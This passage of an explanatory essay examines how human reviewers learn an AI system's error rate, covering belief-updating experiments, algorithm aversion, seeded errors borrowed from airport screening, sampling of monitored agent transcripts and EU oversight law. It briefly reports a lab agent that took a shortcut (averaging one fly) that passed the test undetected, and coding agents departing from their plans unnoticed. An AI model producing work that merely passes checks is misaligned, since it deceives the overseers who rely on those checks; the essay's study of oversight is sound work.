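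They analysed the estimates with item response theory, the family of models behind the student example. In its simplest form, an expected score depends on

ability − difficulty

where the AI has one level of ability for everything. In a richer version, it has a separate ability for each topic, and the model also estimates how closely these abilities go together. The richer version predicted participants' estimates better, so people did notice that an AI was better at some topics than at others. But even after feedback, they expected its abilities to go together much more closely than another person's. In reality, the correlations between topics were similar for the AI models and the people.

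For example, participants who received scores from one of the less accurate AI models lowered their estimates for all four topics after the first round. They had already underrated it on maths and video games, so their estimates for those topics became less accurate. After four rounds, their estimates were still closer to the AI's overall average than its scores on the separate topics justified. In the same way, a clerk who finds several wrong lease obligations might start retracing revenue figures, which the system almost always gets right.

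Another result from Kelly and colleagues counts somewhat against human projection. When participants who received no scores thought they had done badly on a set, they expected another person to have done badly too, but their expectations of the AI varied little with how they thought they had done. They may have thought of the AI as an encyclopaedia, in which an obscure capital city is as easy to look up as a famous one. People might project difficulty onto a machine more when a task seems to require reasoning than when it seems to require only recall, though neither experiment tested this.

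*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* studied what happens when people move from one task to another. The same AI helped participants with grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, but it was right on 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the image trials. Participants did the tasks in random order.

Participants carried some of their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. Those who rated it ten points higher at the end of one task rated it about three points higher at the start of the next. This could partly be because some people trust AI more than others whatever they have seen, although the analysis partly allowed for such differences. The random order provides better evidence, because people who had just seen the AI do well expected more from it in the next task, apparently because they had formed a better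 opinion of it. Walter's dot-guessing experiment found a similar spillover of trust between kinds of pictures.

The paper treats any carry-over between these tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. The same company usually builds all of a chatbot's skills, so competence at grammar is some evidence of competence at travel planning. If systems that are ten points better at grammar are typically three points better at travel planning, participants carried over about the right amount. Carry-over misled them in this experiment because the researchers had set the three accuracy levels far apart. The results don't show whether people expect AI to struggle with what humans find hard, since the researchers didn't compare easy and hard versions of a task. They fit the idea that people judge an AI partly by a single general ability.

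### The same record from three sources

A reviewer's assumptions about what produced a record also affect what she learns from it. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 810, after excluding the fastest and slowest. Each participant saw the same 24 records of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and decided after each record whether to count on the next outcome being a success. The researchers told some participants that an AI's share price predictions had produced the records, others that people's predictions had, and a third group that dice rolls had. A dice roll counted as a success if it beat a hidden threshold.

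Participants were more likely to count on a success when most of the earlier outcomes had been successes. The difference was 61 percentage points when they thought the records came from people, 56 for the AI and 30 for the dice. The gap between people and the AI was significant in a regression but not in a direct comparison, so it is less certain than the gap between either one and the dice.

People drew the weakest conclusions from the dice, where the record was probably most informative. The dice were more predictable than they looked because the hidden threshold stayed the same throughout each record, so six successes out of eight suggested that it was low. If all thresholds from one to six were equally likely, the next roll then had about a 70% chance of success. Participants should therefore have counted on a success after every record with mostly successes, but they did so only about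 65% of the time. Share prices, by contrast, are so hard to predict that somebody who gets six of eight right has probably been lucky.

The answers don't show how confident participants were. A person should count on the next prediction whether they think it has a 51% or a 95% chance of success, so a difference of 56 percentage points in people's choices could come from a much smaller change in their beliefs.

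The order of the outcomes mattered most for the dice, where participants were less likely to expect a success after recent successes. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of luck must soon reverse. For people and the AI, whether successes came early or late made little difference. That is reasonable for a system that never changes, but a reviewer who gives old and new errors the same weight will be slow to notice that an update has made the system worse.

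### When one error counts for too much

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people tended to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it was more accurate than a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. Later studies have found that this aversion depends on the circumstances. According to Herold and colleagues' summary, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people could prefer an algorithm's advice when they thought the algorithm was competent or the task was objective.

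Herold and colleagues' own experiment contains evidence on both sides. Participants did not judge the AI's failures more harshly than a person's. After a record with mostly failures, they were if anything slightly more likely to count on a success from the AI than from a person. But at the end, they chose whether an AI or a person would produce one more record. Among those who had seen dice and those who had seen people's predictions, about 82% in each group chose the AI, compared with only 57% of those who had seen the AI's predictions.

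This looks like algorithm aversion, since seeing the AI fail seems to have put participants off it, while seeing people fail did not make the AI more popular. But participants earned money by predicting whether the source would be right, so a predictably wrong AI would have served them as well as a predictably right one. They may therefore have had reasons other than accuracy for choosing a source.

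Algorithm aversion seems to contradict the evidence that people react too little to an AI's performance. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, participants' ratings moved only about half as far as Bayes' rule required, and the bids for the diagram tool also changed too little. The results may differ partly because studies of algorithm aversion usually record a choice, while the other studies record a rating or a price.

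Suppose the clerk thinks that the system gets 92% of figures right and that she gets 90% right, so she lets it do the work. She holds her estimate of the system as firmly as if she had based it on twenty earlier figures. After one error, she should lower that estimate to 87.6%. If she lowers it only half as far, to 89.8%, she will still think she is better than the system and stop using it. A researcher would need to look at her ratings, not just her choice to abandon the system after one mistake, to see that she has reacted too little.

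High expectations can also make a large reaction to one error reasonable. People often know that software such as a calculator is practically never wrong, and they may think an AI could be like that. Suppose the clerk thinks there is an 80% chance that the system never errs and a 20% chance that it errs on 30% of figures. She expects it to be right 94% of the time. A single error proves it isn't perfect, so her estimate should drop to 70%.

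Suppose she also expects a new colleague to be right 94% of the time, as firmly as if she had already checked twenty of his figures, but never thought he might be perfect. One error should lower her estimate of him only to 89.5%. Given what she believed before, she would be right to lose more trust in the system than in the colleague for the same mistake. In Kelly and colleagues' experiment, people who had received no scores expected the AI to get three more questions out of twelve right than they had themselves, and another person to get only 0.8 more, so people's expectations of AI systems often start higher and have more room to drop. Different starting expectations don't justify continuing to avoid an algorithm after watching it outperform a person.

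Averages can also hide large reactions. In *The Belief Update Gate*, the reanalysis discussed earlier, about two-thirds of ratings did not change after an outcome. A reviewer who ignores most of what she sees may still overreact to the few errors that catch her attention. Human projection may help determine which errors do, because an error that no competent person would make is hard to ignore.

Such an error can outweigh a long record. Suppose the clerk again doesn't know whether she has system A, which gets 2% of figures wrong, or system B, which gets 10% wrong. She starts out thinking the two are equally likely, then traces a hundred figures and finds two wrong. This record favours A by about 170 to one, so she should be 99.4% sure she has A.

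The next figure the clerk checks is 2,025 employees for a bakery that has four. The system has copied the year from the top of the page. Both systems use the same program to turn reports into text, and about once in a thousand figures this program puts the year into the next box. The error is equally likely with A and B, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the clerk should remain 99.4% sure that she has system A.

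But the reviewer judges the blunder as she would a colleague's. A person who can read accounts would not write that a tiny bakery has 2,025 employees, so she treats the mistake as 500 times as likely with the bad system. She now puts the odds at about three to one that she has system B, because she has let one uninformative error outweigh a hundred informative figures.

To become as sure of A as she was before, she would have to trace another 73 figures and find them all correct, which would take almost two and a half hours. If correct figures raise her confidence only half as much as they should, she will need about twice as many. If she has stopped using the system, she won't see any of these figures.

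The clerk can learn something useful from the blunder, but only about a few figures. Other reports may print the year right beside the number of employees, and she should trace that number whenever they do. She has no reason to trace more revenue figures.

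## How can a review process be designed so that people learn from it?

A clerk who has just seen the system report that a bakery has 2,025 employees needs a reminder that the system got 98 of the previous hundred figures right. Her firm can remind her, and it can also collect evidence that she couldn't gather alone. The table lists seven changes the firm could make to the review process.

| Change | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
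|---|---|---|---|
| Fully verify a random sample | Reviewers see a biased selection and miss silent errors | Hours spent tracing correct figures | Sound as measurement; little is known about what reviewers learn from it |
| Record the reviewer's answer first | The AI's answer influences hers | She does the work the AI was meant to save | Experiments on AI review, with mixed results |
| Seed known errors | Nobody knows what share of errors reviewers catch | Writing realistic errors and removing them afterwards | Long use in airports; in AI review, short experiments and tests of AI reviewers |
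| Report results by task type, with counts | One average hides the weak spots | Fewer cases of each type | Some experiments on AI, which suggest that people still generalise too much |
| State what a result implies | People ignore data that they have to interpret | A wrong conclusion misleads everyone | Best evidence comes from farming |
| Pool records across reviewers | One person sees too few errors | Reviewers need a shared standard | Airports |
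| Restart the count after an update | The old record describes a different system | New checks after each update | Follows from probability theory, not from an experiment |

### Verifying a random sample

Each week, the firm could have an auditor trace 100 figures drawn at random from everything the system produces, including those that skip the clerk's queue. This would take three hours and twenty minutes a week. If ten of the 500 figures traced over five weeks were wrong, the system's error rate would probably be between 1% and 3.6%.

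The auditor should note which wrong figures a clerk had already accepted. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar record for companies that use AI to develop AI. A company would randomly select outputs and track whether a person reviewed each one, how much AI helped with the review, what defects the output had and when somebody discovered them.

At the largest AI companies, people mostly review what software has picked out. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the companies' own figures. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, which is at most one in a million of all transcripts. These reviewers can learn how often a flag is justified, but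 almost nothing about the transcripts that the monitors did not flag.

If reviewers also read 50 random unflagged transcripts a week and found nothing wrong for a year, they could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 0.12% of unflagged transcripts have a recognisable problem. With 50 million transcripts a week, that could still mean tens of thousands of problems weekly, so random sampling alone can't rule out rare failures.

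### Recording the reviewer's answer first

If the clerk writes down her own answer before she sees the system's, the system can't influence it. The firm can then use her agreement rate as evidence, and it can score both answers when the correct one arrives.

This may also protect her ability to judge the system. Several tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant for three months enjoyed the work because they learned from the assistant's answers. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* warns that such learning can make reviewers' judgements depend on the system they are supposed to assess.

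*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that making people think for themselves before they take an AI's advice can reduce overreliance, but this doesn't necessarily teach them how reliable the AI is. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who formed their own view first were no better at noticing the AI's decline. Participants in the experiment with 160 faces recorded their own estimate every time and still showed no sign of learning about the AI. A recorded answer can be used as evidence later, but someone still has to compare it with the correct answer.

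If the clerk worked out every figure herself first, she would lose all the time that the system saves, but she could do it for 25 randomly chosen figures a week in 50 minutes. A programmer can hardly write her own version of everything an agent writes, but she can write down beforehand what the code should return in a few cases. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, a participant who wrote down the correct result for a refunded charge would have had a test that exposed the silent defect.

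### Seeding known errors

Suppose the firm's reviewers go through 10,000 outputs and correctly flag 80 real errors. The firm has also hidden 100 errors of its own among the outputs, and the reviewers catch 40 of them. Their catch rate is therefore about 40%, and

real errors ≈ real errors caught / catch rate = 80 / 0.4 = 200

The system's error rate is about 2%, and about 120 wrong figures are still in the database. Without the seeded errors, the firm would have estimated the rate at 0.8%, based on the 80 errors it saw in 10,000 outputs.

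A hundred seeded errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate, with a 95% range of about 30% to 50%. The number of real errors could therefore be from about 160 to 260, an error rate of 1.6% to 2.6%. Luck also affects how many real errors the reviewers catch, and allowing for this widens the error-rate range to about 1.5% to 2.7%. To get a range this narrow from a random sample, an auditor would have to trace about 2,100 figures, which would take 70 hours.

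The calculation is simple because it assumes that reviewers catch real errors as often as seeded ones. If they catch seeded errors twice as often, their catch rate for real errors is 20% and there are 400 real errors, twice the estimate. Adding more seeded errors of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this bias.

The firm can check the assumption by tracing a random sample of 500 figures that reviewers accepted, which takes less than 17 hours. The sample should contain about six real errors if 120 remain in total, or about sixteen if 320 remain.

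Somebody has to invent the seeded errors, keep a list of them, and remove the 60 that reviewers missed before a customer sees them. Somebody also has to confirm that the 80 flagged figures were wrong. If seeding makes the reviewers more alert, the estimate for these 10,000 outputs is still valid, because the real errors were in the same queue, but the reviewers may catch fewer real errors in a week without seeding.

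### Lessons from airport security

Airports have long tested their baggage screeners in this way. Threat image projection software inserts an X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the software put it there. In the European Union, screeners who find too few of these threats must take extra training.

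*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million seeded threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It compared the results with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who were one standard deviation better at finding seeded threats had nearly 1.5 times the odds of catching the item in a covert test.

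But screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower share than they found of the seeded threats. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who finds 90% of seeded threats probably won't find 90% of real ones. Seeded threats are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats get through, and the firm's calculation needs that estimate. A firm with the same problem would overestimate its catch rate and think its system is better than it is. Even the covert tests measure only how often screeners find items that the airport's own quality-control team chose.

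Seeded threats can be too easy to find because they look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on images from an airport's system. Threats that lay at an odd angle to the other items were easier to find, but this affected only about one image in six. The researchers calculate that without this advantage, the miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

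Reviewers may also come to recognise the seeded errors. Screeners caught a larger share of seeded threats over the four years of Buser and colleagues' data, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the pictures. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its pictures each year. If the firm reuses the same hundred wrong figures, its clerks will soon memorise them.

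### Seeded errors in AI review

Some experiments on human reviewers used planted errors, but participants worked for only minutes or hours. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies measure the share of planted errors their human reviewers miss. Most of the recent work with planted errors tests AI reviewers instead.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the reviewers caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. If the clerk's firm plants only wrong numbers, it won't learn whether its reviewers notice a loan that the system left out.

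*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses errors of several types, from subtle to blatant, and puts only four in each copy of a paper so that errors stay fairly rare. It also gives the AI reviewers a clean copy to see how often they raise false alarms. Both papers acknowledge that the errors they use may not resemble naturally occurring ones.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) measures both things the firm needs to know. The researchers inserted 90 mistakes into papers to see how many an AI checker would find. They also assessed how many of 316 problems the checker had flagged in published papers were real.

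*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer with seeded errors much like the clerk's. The model reviewed drafts about company accounts, and some drafts contained a figure from the wrong period, a figure from another company or transposed digits. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. A catch rate depends on effort as well as skill, so a rate that the firm measures in a quiet week will overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch on the busy last day of the quarter.

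### Reporting results that people can use

Suppose the auditor checks 450 revenue figures and 50 lease obligations, and finds that four of the revenue figures and ten of the lease obligations are wrong. If she reports the two results separately, the clerk knows to look at the leases, which would not be clear from the accurate total of 14 wrong figures out of 500. The clerk can also see that the lease result rests on only 50 cases, which are compatible with an error rate anywhere from 10% to 34%. The auditor could narrow this range by sampling 250 figures of each type, but she would then have to weight the results to get an overall error rate.

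Catch rates also need to be broken down by type of error. In the covert tests at the airport, screeners' odds of finding a knife were about half their odds of finding a gun, so their overall catch rate depended on what the testers carried.

Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To make 76% of the final results correct, people had to review 39.2% of the work with one system and 29.6% with the other, probably because the second system's errors were easier to locate.

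Separate results may not be enough, because people who received an AI's scores topic by topic still expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at others. The seaweed farmers ignored trial data until someone summarised it, which suggests that the firm should also state the conclusion, for example "Trace every lease obligation until further notice." The firm should show the counts next to this instruction, so that a clerk who keeps finding correct lease obligations can question the instruction.

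Airports have found that feedback on test threats, which software inserts into screening images, can mislead screeners. A screener who reports a threat and learns that the software did not insert one may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Similarly, a clerk who flags a figure and reads "This was not a test" might accept the figure after all. The message should say "This was not a test, so the figure may really be wrong. Please trace it."

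### Pooling records and starting again

If 1% of the thousand figures the clerk checks each week contain seeded errors, she sees about ten of them. Ten clerks together see about a hundred, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about ten percentage points. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) advised airports to aggregate data and to use a large, representative set of threats.

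Judging one person takes longer. Buser and colleagues found that each screener at the airport they studied had to see roughly 100 seeded threats before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than luck. They strongly recommend at least 80% if a poor score has consequences for the screener, and reaching 80% took 214 threats on average. The clerk would need about 21 weeks to see that many seeded errors.

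Pooling reviewers' results can distort the estimate of real errors unless the firm seeds errors in proportion to each reviewer's workload. Suppose one reviewer checks 2,000 outputs and catches 60% of errors, while another checks 8,000 and catches 30%. If each gets 50 seeded errors, their pooled catch rate will be 45%. If 2% of the outputs contain real errors, the reviewers will catch 72 of the 200, but the firm will divide 72 by 45% and estimate that there were only 160.

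Reviewers who pool their records also need to agree on what counts as an error. The tutors in the three-month study didn't agree, and one noticed that he saw something as a problem in one chat and "as the opposite" in another. The researchers argue that a better interface can reveal such disagreements, but that the teaching team or the company has to decide what the AI should do.

When the supplier updates the model, the firm should start a new count. If reviewers trace 30 figures, which takes an hour, and find no errors, the new error rate is probably below 10%. Lowering that limit to 2% takes 150 figures without an error, or five hours. If the update seems minor, the firm could keep some of the old evidence by treating a record of 100 errors in 5,000 figures as if it were one error in 50. The old record then still affects the estimate, but a few new errors can outweigh it.

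Reviewers can do this only if someone tells them about updates. One developer in a study of people who oversee software agents said that another team had set up the agent and probably chose the model. Reviewers also need to know when a system's instructions change. In the tutors' study, the researchers rewrote the assistant's instructions in week nine to make its explanations shorter and its hints less revealing, so an error count that ran through week nine would have combined errors from two versions of the assistant.

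### Should reviewers learn how reliable a system is, or should someone tell them?

Arguably, reviewers should not be expected to learn a system's reliability from their own reviews. A reviewer meets few errors, misses many of them and may not notice what the ones she catches have in common. She could learn from one sentence of an audit what she might not learn in a year of reviewing. She would then judge each output herself and take the error rate from the audit.

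This works only if she uses the number. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* did, at least roughly. Its instructions stated that each lookup took three minutes and each missed error lost ten hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 minutes divided by 600 minutes). It checked more when the researchers told it that errors were more common, though not exactly as the paper's theory predicted. People may be less likely to use the number. In the experiment with 160 faces, those who learned the AI's accuracy used its advice in much the same way as those who didn't.

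An audit also counts only the failures that somebody thought to define. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report by the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that tested AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to calculate how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer was close enough to pass the laboratory's test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

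*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that tests before deployment can't cover everything a flexible agent might do, and that thorough testing of long tasks costs more than most organisations can afford. It also argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs. It therefore recommends that people supervise agents while the agents work, instead of relying on audits or reviewers' impressions.

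Measurement is clearly better for establishing how often known kinds of error occur, but reviewers see outputs every day, so they are better placed to notice a new kind or a change since the last audit. If the clerk suspects that figures for small companies have been bad since Tuesday's update, an auditor can trace 60 of them in two hours. The auditor should find about one error if the rate is still 2%, and about six if it has risen to 10%. The clerk doesn't need to estimate the rate, but she needs to notice that something is odd and have someone to tell.

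Neither will find an error that looks correct to both the clerk and the auditor, such as a figure they accept because they misunderstand the same accounting rule. A disastrous error that occurs once in a million outputs will probably also escape both until it does harm.

### How people oversee AI at work

People are the main check on AI agents in many organisations. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

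For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced software developers in mid-2025 about how they oversee coding agents. The developers set limits before the agent starts, for example by listing files it must not delete. They plan the work with it, divide large tasks into small ones and review the result. They rarely watch the agent while it works.

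Some reviewers were thorough, and one said he read and approved every line. But many used shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, glanced over the results, or trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, and said the lines "looked legit". Another ran the same request on two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

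These shortcuts save time, and Dhanorkar and colleagues call them necessary adaptations rather than laziness, but they also limit what developers can learn. A developer who reads only the plan won't discover that the agent departed from it, and will come to believe that agents follow their plans. Developers do adjust their instructions after failures they remember, but they can't reliably estimate how often an agent fails from a few memorable cases.

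Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the developers gave their agents small tasks. The interviews record what developers say they do and don't measure how many errors they miss. Passi is an author of both this study and the Data & Society report, so the two are not fully independent.

Looking beyond the final output, as the biologists did, takes time. Passi and Singh mention a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. Reading them would take about half an hour. Their report recommends that organisations get access to such records before they adopt an agent, and give reviewers the time, training and authority to act on what they find. An organisation could reduce the time needed by examining the full record for a random sample of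 tasks.

The tutors' study shows how making review more pleasant can make it less informative. The eight tutors each had to review at least five student conversations a week and found the work repetitive. They liked a new filter that let them choose conversations by length and other features. But if they choose the conversations that interest them, their error counts no longer represent the assistant's ordinary work. The firm could assign the tutors a few random conversations and let them choose the rest.

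Seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery after the researchers added the filter, comments on the tutors' feedback, and other features. The sample is tiny and several things changed at once, so it isn't clear which helped. Feeling more competent also doesn't show that the tutors judged the assistant more accurately.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and probably doesn't cover the clerk's system. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand the systems' abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret outputs correctly. Overseers must also be able to ignore or reverse an output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

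These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

The Act does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch or how accurately they must judge a system's reliability. An employer could give its reviewers a manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without finding out whether they catch any errors.

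Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, criticised this gap while the Act was still a proposal. He wanted a compulsory test of human oversight for every high-risk use. At its simplest, the test would compare the results of human oversight with the results if nobody had intervened. If people failed to prevent harm or made things worse, he wanted the law to limit or prohibit reliance on their oversight.

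The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study who had the better AI would have failed this test, because they would have been right more often if they had accepted all its recommendations.

Counting correct decisions could also make useful oversight look harmful. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs, and reviewers correct 50 of them but introduce errors into 99 outputs that were right. The total rises to 149 errors, but the reviewers may still have done more good than harm if the 50 errors they corrected would have ruined companies and the 99 they introduced were minor. A fair test would have to weight errors by the harm they do.

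Walter also wanted the tests to examine whether feedback on past decisions improves oversight. He based this on the dot-guessing experiment, which he took at the time as a sign that feedback helps people learn about an algorithm. In his later dissertation, he leaves open whether it does.

Testing reviewers before a system goes into use can't show how they will behave after months of seeing hardly any errors. Seeding the real queue with known errors could keep testing them, provided someone regularly checks whether the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.
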